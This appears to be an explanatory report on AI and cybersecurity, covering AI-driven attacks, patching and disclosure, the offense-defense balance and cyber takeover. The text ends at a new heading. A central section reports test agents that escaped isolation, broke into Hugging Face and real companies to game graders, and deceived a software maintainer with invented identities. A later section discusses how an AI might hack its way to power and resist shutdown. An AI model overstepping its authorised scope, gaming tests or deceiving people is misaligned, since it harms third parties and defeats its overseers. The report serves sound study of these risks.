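### Noise, simple flaws and broken exploits

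These attacks mostly use old methods. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team, said attackers were still going after known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Google describes the flaws that the frameworks find and exploit as "low complexity".

The agents are also noisy. One using ARTEX caused 27 logged events in 23 seconds while it checked what a stolen cloud account could do, a pace that identifies it as a machine. In another case, several agents seem to have overwritten one another's work. An attacker using ARTEX sent a test email to more than 1,300 of a victim's staff. Software that monitors individual machines stopped some attempts at lateral movement, which suggests that the defences missing from AISI's early ranges make a difference.

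Even so, defenders may have little time to react. In one ARTEX campaign, the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, and in the fastest case only 15 minutes. Microsoft says attackers can also make ARTEX vary its network addresses to avoid simple blocking. The known attacks are probably noisier than most, since companies are less likely to catch the quiet ones.

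Many AI-written exploits don't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online after two flaws in PHP, a widely used language for building websites, were patched on 21 October. Most were useless and probably written by language models. Security teams had to check them while also looking for real attacks. A broken exploit is much less of a problem for an attacker, because an agent can discard it and try again.

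Google expects attack agents to become stealthier and less dependent on people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google predicted sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. OKDiario reports the forecast as attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months.

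## Have AI agents broken into real systems without being asked?

Yes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to try to pass their test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then found that agents in their own tests had attacked real organisations or people. In every case, the models were running without some of their usual safeguards, and the known harm was limited.

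These cases bear on takeover differently from attacks by criminals and states, in which a person usually chose the target and the AI did the work. An AI that seized power for itself would have to take steps nobody had requested. Suppose the print shop's owner asks an agent to test the shop's website. The agent can't get in, so it breaks into the firm that stores the shop's backups and looks for passwords there. The owner set the task, but nobody chose the backup firm as a target. A filter on users' requests might not prevent this, because the owner asked for nothing harmful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats misuse and unauthorised action by the model as two separate routes to severe harm.

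### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI.

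On 7 July OpenAI began running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, with tens of thousands of agents. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but agents found ways to message one another and reach the internet. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, those 1,200 were at most 6% of the total.

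On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents found flaws that let them read files on Hugging Face's servers and then run commands there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They went from running code in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, including files from another hacking benchmark.

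About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Nearly all the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

Unlike AISI's early ranges, Hugging Face had people defending it. They caught the attack without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. They cut off the agents' access on 13 July. But a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had all stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. An outside process probably ended their runs, so it is unclear how long the full group could have kept its access.

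### What were the agents looking for?

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secrets that count as proof of success. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to also check how they had obtained each secret. Much of the attack was an attempt to get around this check. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the secrets.

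An AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, labelling 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. This ranking is uncertain because most agents had both motives, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions, but the agents were trying to pass the test whichever motive was stronger.

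The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their permission. One noted that the user had authorised attacks only on the test's own server. Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope but the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access, on the grounds that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

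The investigators' evidence also has limits. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They could not rule out that it had misled them, and in one case it played down an agent's plainly deceptive conduct. At least 96 of the records contained small falsifications by agents testing ways to fool the grader. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. The investigators stated that any removals they had left unexplained were not important to their conclusions.

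### Missed warnings

OpenAI's own systems had shown signs of trouble for two months. On 8 May an agent that couldn't finish a spreadsheet task tried to break through to the internet. Within days other agents were leaving one another notes, and by 26 May some had got online. An internal team noticed around then. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents used an internal service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing three days later.

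Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The company acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. The discovery began with an alert about OpenAI's own research systems, where agents had gained administrator control of a server cluster. Some of those agents used a different unreleased model and had recovered keys left behind from earlier agents' unauthorised access, which made their own access easier.

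### Claude and the three companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic ran with the testing firm Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. Anthropic had also turned off its usual misuse filters and monitoring.

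In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the model's fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that computer to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

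Anthropic cautiously noted that its newest model had behaved best. This is very weak evidence of a trend, because it comes from three different situations with only one or a few runs of each.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's agents manipulated real people over an extended period, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reported. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations.

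Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The gap between the models may be smaller than it looks, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into software that other people would install, which is called a supply-chain attack. It researched the maintainers of an open-source project and invented several people to vouch for its code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without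 being told to.

| Case | What the agents reached | Known harm | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Several groups of Hugging Face servers | Theft of credentials, private code and data | Hugging Face cut them off after about two days; OpenAI identified them after nine |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's systems and database | Theft of credentials; access to several hundred rows of data | Anthropic's review in late July |
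| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers, then more of one company's systems | Theft of that company's credentials | The same review |
| Anthropic's unreleased model | One company's web application | Unauthorised access | The same review |
| AISI's agents | A public software project and people connected with it | None found | A security alert, about three days after the first action |

Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had detected the break-in.

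Break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed, while unsanctioned actions occurred in one in 12 of AISI's runs. These rates aren't comparable because AISI counted failed attempts as well as successes, and all its runs used the same hard challenge with open internet access.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote of AISI's result that, with internet access on and the filters off, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" to him. Others suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, since AISI doesn't sell the models and had to admit to weaknesses in its own monitoring.

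### A simulated supply-chain attack

Testers can also look for this behaviour in simulations, without risk to real people. In independent tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model sometimes asked for permission and carried on without getting it.

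OpenAI's system card for Astra describes these tests but also presents the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two findings may be compatible, because ordinary coding probably gives an agent much less reason to attack anyone than a security test does.

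### Bad tests or disobedient agents?

One explanation is that the testers gave persistent agents impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and left a way out. Impossible tasks clearly mattered at OpenAI. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. This may be partly because agents with hard tasks worked longer and had more time to find the board.

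The missing safeguards also mattered. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. If that reduction had applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to find the first flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

Anthropic called its own cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. This is fairly convincing for the runs in which Claude believed it was in a simulation, but less so for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and did not stop. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but its detailed account describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs.

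Flaws in the tests explain how the agents were able to go out of bounds better than they explain why the agents did so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the limits of their task. Some of AISI's tasks looked unsolvable when they weren't, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. This suggests a learned habit that could reappear in other settings, not just a reaction to one faulty test.

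None of this shows that the agents had aims unrelated to their tasks. The best evidence for such aims is that some agents deliberately risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. But OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, and many of the agents that took this risk believed they had already failed. Their behavior shows that agents will help one another in ways nobody requested, but not that they shared a lasting goal.

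One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader of the post suggested that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do so. The two readings are compatible, because there is strong evidence that an agent can aim only to finish its task and still ignore the limits on how it may do so. Even if the reader is right, the incident is still a warning, since control over other people's computers is useful for many tasks.

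### How to tell them apart

Testers could change one condition at a time. They could give the same agents solvable and impossible tasks, with and without an explicit ban on outside targets, and make it more or less obvious that a target is real. If the attacks stopped whenever the ban was explicit and the target plainly real, the test design would be the main cause. OpenAI's experiment changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so it can't separate their effects.

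It would also help to see what agents do after they pass. An agent that is only trying to get a high score has no reason to keep stolen access once it has the score, so keeping it would suggest a further aim. We can't tell from the Hugging Face case because so many runs ended abruptly.

Another clue is whom the agents try to deceive. At OpenAI they worked hard to fool an automatic grader, but Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they were hiding from people. The AISI agent that edited its posts after a challenge was apparently trying to fool a person. If agents regularly hid from the people who could shut them down, that would be much stronger evidence for the more worrying reading. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in Astra's system card.

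Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such experiments on the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful and how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from leading companies acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results.

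## Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders probably don't gain as much as attackers yet. AI helps owners find flaws in their own software, but a flaw stays useful to attackers until someone has written a fix and installed it on each machine. Those steps have sped up much less than the search for flaws. Defenders could still gain more in the long run if they remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

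### The case for each side

A company that searches its own software has advantages that most intruders lack. It has the source code, it can test openly, and it can search before release, when a flaw can't yet harm customers. Big Sleep, for example, found its first SQLite flaw before the affected code was released. One fix can also protect every customer who installs it.

The usual reply is that attackers need only one unpatched computer, so defenders must patch every one. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and each has a 0.5% chance of missing an update. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one computer misses the update is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

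But breaking into one machine usually gives an intruder only a foothold. To reach the customer database, for example, the intruder must take several more steps unnoticed, and the defenders need to catch only one of them. The foothold's value depends on the rest of the network and on whether anyone checks the alarms.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens to attackers' supply of zero-days when both sides get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker's finds are zero-days only if the defender has missed them, so the expected number of zero-days is:

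A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 zero-days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the attacker has 9 again, and at 100, none. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is worth much more than twice as much finished as half built, because attackers can go around half a wall.

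The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which fits 2026 poorly. If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the formula becomes A × (1 − fD/N). If f is a quarter and both sides find all 100 flaws, attackers can still use 75. With equal effort on both sides, the number of flaws attackers can use peaks when each side has found N/(2f). If f is below one half, that peak is beyond N, so every improvement in searching helps attackers.

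The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use similar AI models, they will find more of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe showed favours defenders. This advantage also depends on defenders fixing the shared flaws quickly.

### Are there too many flaws to find?

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether defenders can find and fix so many flaws that few remain for attackers. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defenders' searches barely reduce the number attackers have. The best study available by 2019 supported his argument but did not settle the question.

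The answer depends heavily on how many flaws the program has. If each side finds 50 flaws at random in a program with 100, they will have about 25 in common. If the program has 10,000, they will probably have none in common.

People searching separately for flaws now seem to find the same ones much more often. Google's *Expanding Transparency* cites 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that if someone finds a bug with AI tools, somebody else has probably found it too. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

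Part of the rise in duplicates may be due to the growth in reports. If people search at random, duplicates grow roughly with the square of the number of reports, so four times as many reports would produce about 16 times as many duplicates.

Duplicate reports do not show that flaws are running out, because people with the same tools may be finding the same part of a very large stock, and the next model may find another part. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says that Google's Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year.

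### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from an attacker's first working exploit to the moment a given machine receives the patch. Suppose AI makes finding a flaw in the print shop's software 10 times faster, writing an exploit 20 times faster and releasing a patch 4 times faster, but the shop's owner still takes 60 days to install updates. These figures are invented:

| | Before AI | With AI |
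|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 100 days | 10 days |
| Writing an exploit | 20 days | 1 day |
| Writing and releasing a patch | 40 days | 10 days |
| Installing the patch | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Window if both sides start searching together** | 80 days | 69 days |
| **Window if the attacker waits for the patch** | 40 days | 59 days |

If attackers and defenders start looking for a flaw at the same time, the time spent finding it cancels out. Systems are then exposed for the time it takes to release and install a patch, minus the time the attacker spends on the exploit. With AI, installation accounts for most of this exposure. Halving the patch release time again would shorten it by only 5 days, while installing the patch within a week would shorten it by 53.

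If the attacker learns of the flaw from the patch, AI lengthens the window for attack. Writing an exploit used to take 20 days and now takes one, so the owner has less time to install the patch first. Many attacks in 2026 began from patches in this way.

The shop also faces more flaws. If each side used to find a new flaw every 100 days and now finds one every 10, the average number of usable flaws at any moment rises from 0.8 (80/100) to 6.9 (69/10). The shop is more exposed overall, even though each flaw stays open for 69 days instead of 80. Its exposure falls only if flaws become scarcer or the owner installs patches faster.

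The one-day figure for writing an exploit is plausible. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time after a patch comes out. Attackers may not even have to wait for the patch, because agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw, Anil Madhavapeddy argued, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He said this weakens the secrecy that open-source projects rely on while they prepare a fix.

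### 530 reported, 75 patched

Anthropic estimated that by 22 May 2026 it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

The 14% understates how many of the flaws maintainers will eventually fix. They were still early in the 90 days that Anthropic gave them, and Anthropic could miss a patch if a project published no advisory. Some of the 530 may not have been serious flaws, because Anthropic relied on its own model's severity ratings for reports that nobody had checked. But Anthropic also partly blamed the low number on overloaded maintainers.

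Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average probably covers only flaws already patched, which would leave out the slowest cases. If maintainers had patched all 530 flaws at a steady rate over four weeks, for an average wait of two weeks, they would have patched 14% of them in about four days.

Later figures suggest that many repairs take months. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity, showed 629 known patches for 5,087 reports (12%). Most of those reports were fairly recent, but even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that group after more than five months. The true share of real flaws fixed could be higher, because some reports were false and Anthropic doesn't see every patch. Still, 39% is below the 50% at which better searching could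 start to help defenders in the adjusted model.

Assessing a vulnerability report often takes longer than writing the fix. Curl's lead developer told a conference in October that assessing each report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the problem (Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). The OpenSSL team's security inbox grew from about nine messages a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

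People who send AI bug reports can do more of this checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Companies that own the code and employ people to fix it have done much better. Customers of an Anthropic scanning tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Google patched Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported, covered by 62 CVE numbers, according to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. Both figures come from Anthropic, and neither includes the number of flaws still open, so they can't be compared with the 12% repair rate.

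### Shorter deadlines

Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker a deadline before publishing the details. Project Zero used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for customers to install it. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* cuts the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, with extensions for those making progress, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. This wait may help against attackers who lack a capable model, though Project Zero considers it pointless.

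Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that vendors told Project Zero a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that they might have to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually burn out and give up. Existing deadlines were already hard to meet. Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had passed the 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

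A short disclosure deadline makes sense if attackers have probably found the flaw already, since secrecy then protects nobody. If they haven't, publishing an unfixed flaw exposes every machine that has it to attack. Anthropic and Project Zero both say independent rediscovery is becoming more likely, but neither has published an estimate of how often the person who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker.

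### Machines that never get the patch

A patch often has to pass through several organisations. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) reports that applications contain many open-source components, and that each needs its own patch and new release, in sequence. Most open-source applications don't come with a list of their components, so an application's owner may not know that a flaw affects it. Even a list wouldn't show which components are no longer maintained.

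Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. The flaw let attackers forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The project has fixed it, but a device with the faulty code is safe only after its maker adopts the fix and its owner installs it. Anthropic's count of patches does not measure whether owners have installed them.

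If the maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting the device, it may stay vulnerable for as long as it is in use. AI could write a patch, but someone would have to check it, because even the best systems in DARPA's contest produced wrong patches. They would also have to find a way to install it. Otherwise the owner has to replace the device, disconnect it or limit what it can reach on the network.

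### A head start of 4 to 7 months

Defenders also get a head start when developers give them early access to a strong model. The head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards, most likely an open-weight one, which anyone can download, modify and run privately.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 was seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it, on the short tasks but did worse than Opus 4.5 on the network. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

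AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such tests. It also warned that the lag may not predict when open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with its US counterpart and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models at writing exploits. The lag may therefore be longer for exploit writing, the skill that improved most in April.

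Some fixes take longer than seven months to reach the public. The Android update containing SQLite's fix took 339 days. A company that updates its own servers within days could use the head start well, but the owner of an old router could not.

### Detection and response

Faster detection could protect a machine that has no patch. An AI system that monitors alarms overnight could cut off an intruder hours before staff arrive. But there is much less published evidence that AI detects and stops intruders than that it finds flaws.

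Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. This is one success reported by the model's developer, which doesn't say whether the bank's usual checks would have caught the transfer. A better test would measure how long security teams take to contain the same intrusions with and without AI, and how many false alarms they handle.

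### The long-run case for defence

The optimists' strongest point is that a flaw removed before release never endangers anyone. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the balance would clearly favour defence if owners could find the large majority of flaws in their software faster than new ones appeared. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make checking before release much more effective.

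The second half of that condition could be hard to meet because AI also writes code. If programmers add 50 flaws a year to a program and defenders remove half of the existing flaws each year, the total settles at 100. If faster programming raises the number added to 150 a year, the total settles at 300 unless defenders also remove a larger share.

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares fears that the balance will be badly upset to failed predictions that oil shortages would cause collapse. Rising losses would presumably lead owners to spend more on defence, much as high oil prices encouraged people to find more oil. But the people who lose money are often not the ones who maintain the software. Most users of open-source code pay nothing for it, so higher losses don't automatically lead to funding for more maintainers.

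Owners could also remove whole classes of flaw by rewriting old programs in memory-safe languages, and AI might make this affordable. These languages prevent most memory errors, such as the print shop's missing length check, by checking lengths and tracking which memory is in use. About two thirds of the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, but the share may be lower in other software, since Anthropic's searches covered many programs in older languages that lack these checks. Programs that mix memory-safe languages with older ones can still have memory errors. One of those on the dashboard was in a file written in Rust, a memory-safe language, in the network monitor Suricata, which also contains C code.

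A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone has tried. A proof could establish that no photograph will make the caption reader write outside its memory. AI could help by writing the long proofs, which a small, trusted program can then check.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification doesn't say that patients must not see one another's prescriptions, a proven program can still reveal them. A proof about the caption reader also wouldn't stop an intruder who logs in with the administrator's password.

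## What would a takeover by cyber means require, and how much has been shown?

A takeover by cyber means would require an AI to break into many different systems, stay hidden or survive discovery, and turn its access into power that people could not take back. AI systems can now break into a wide range of software, but there is little evidence that they can hide from defenders who are looking for them, and none that they can turn access into lasting control. Criminals and spies have broken into networks for decades without gaining control of a country, so even a large advantage for attackers would not be enough by itself.

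### How the argument goes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with several "cognitive superpowers", including the ability to hack into software across the world, according to Holden Karnofsky's summary in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The same AI could improve itself, manipulate people, make money, invent weapons and avoid any plan that humans might detect in time. These abilities would reinforce one another. For example, the AI could use stolen computers to develop better AI, which could then steal more computers.

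Bostrom's AI is far more capable than any human, but Karnofsky argued that AIs about as capable as people could also win, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using another researcher's estimates, he calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number equals 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers.

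Karnofsky expects the AIs to look for computers that are safe from shutdown, because people could otherwise switch off their servers. At first, they might exploit security holes in their own developer's servers to make it look as if they were doing normal work. Later, they might hack into computers worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. They could also persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them. Karnofsky calls these details speculative. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do so.

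Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a probability to each premise of its argument instead of assuming that AIs would want power. As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarizes it, the argument requires AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, engineering and persuasion. Some of these systems must also seek power for goals their developers did not intend, and succeed to the point that humanity permanently loses control.

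Hacking test results mainly concern the premise about ability. The unrequested attack on Hugging Face also bears on power-seeking, though the agents showed no clear sign of an aim beyond their test. Neither the test results nor the attack shows that humanity would be unable to regain control.

### Money, disruption and direct control

Hacking could help an AI obtain money and computing power, disable its opponents, or directly control weapons and infrastructure.

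The evidence is strongest that intrusions can supply money and computing power. Intruders have already run up charges of more than $100,000 a day on a victim's cloud account. That would pay for nearly 600 attacks a day like the one GPT-6.2 Astra carried out on AISI's Zero Energy network, at the median cost of $168 per run. But a victim who notices the bill can close the account, so the AI would have to keep finding new ones. Hijacking ordinary office computers would help much less, because the largest models need specialised hardware.

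Disabling opponents means shutting down the communications, payments or military systems that people would use to respond. An outage gives the attacker time, but any lasting gain depends on what the attacker can do before engineers restore the systems. Unlike a foreign army, an AI runs in data centres that need electricity, cooling and network connections, so a widespread blackout could shut it down too unless it had protected its own supply.

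Direct control is the most demanding. An attacker who gets into the computers of a power company may be able to open switches, but staff can often operate equipment by hand or disconnect it from the network. Most weapons need people to fuel, load and repair them. Karnofsky points out that AIs might already be operating large numbers of drones and robots by then, because people had found it useful to let them. In that case the AIs would need to do much less hacking.

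The skill an AI needs therefore depends on its goal. A thief can succeed even if many victims notice, as long as some money gets through, while an AI trying to run a country's power grid has to keep its access as the grid's owners try to remove it.

### Five requirements

The newest evidence on breadth comes from GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI also reported that its researchers had used the model to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla credited OpenAI's researchers with several of the flaws it fixed in October, so part of that claim has outside support.

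The Linux exploits are less useful to an intruder than their number might lead readers to think, because the intruder would still need a way in. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* explains that they give full control to someone who already has limited access to the machine, and that OpenAI obtained the results in controlled environments. But Linux runs on many servers, phones and routers, so a large supply of such exploits could help an attacker on very different kinds of device.

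The table compares each requirement with the strongest evidence so far:

| Requirement | Strongest evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth across different systems | Exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws; exploit chains against a hardened browser and operating system | Many flaws in a few products are not access to every kind of system; the Linux exploits need an existing foothold |
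| Stealth against active defenders | Claude's break-ins during tests went unnoticed for up to about three months | Those victims were not looking for an AI; no public test has pitted an agent against a capable security team through a whole intrusion |
| Persistence after discovery | Cairn agents created lasting administrator accounts; OpenAI's agents reused keys left by earlier agents | Hugging Face cut off its intruders; nobody has shown an agent surviving a determined effort to remove it |
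| Reach into industrial and isolated networks | Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts; attackers using AI agents breached two Swiss infrastructure operators | Switzerland reported no major outages; no public test required an agent to cross into a network with no outside connection |
| Turning access into lasting control | None; the nearest evidence is an agent that invented people to vouch for its code | A human maintainer rejected the code, and winning that argument would not have given the agent power over an institution |

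Some of these requirements are harder than others, and progress on one may not help with another. GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5% of ExploitGym's tasks, compared with 17% for Mythos Preview in May, although the test conditions may have differed. This is rapid progress in exploitation, but we can't tell from it whether an agent could keep its access after the owner replaced the machine.

Persistence may be easier if an AI controls the computers it runs on. Karnofsky's scenario begins with AIs breaking into their developer's servers, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's agents compromised parts of its research infrastructure. However, the agents did not use that access to prevent the company from shutting them down, and it is unclear whether they could have.

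Reaching an isolated network usually requires a person to carry in a device or connect a cable. An AI could trick or pay someone to do this, so a test that uses only computers may underestimate the AI's reach. But anyone who helps might also report it.

### Would anyone notice?

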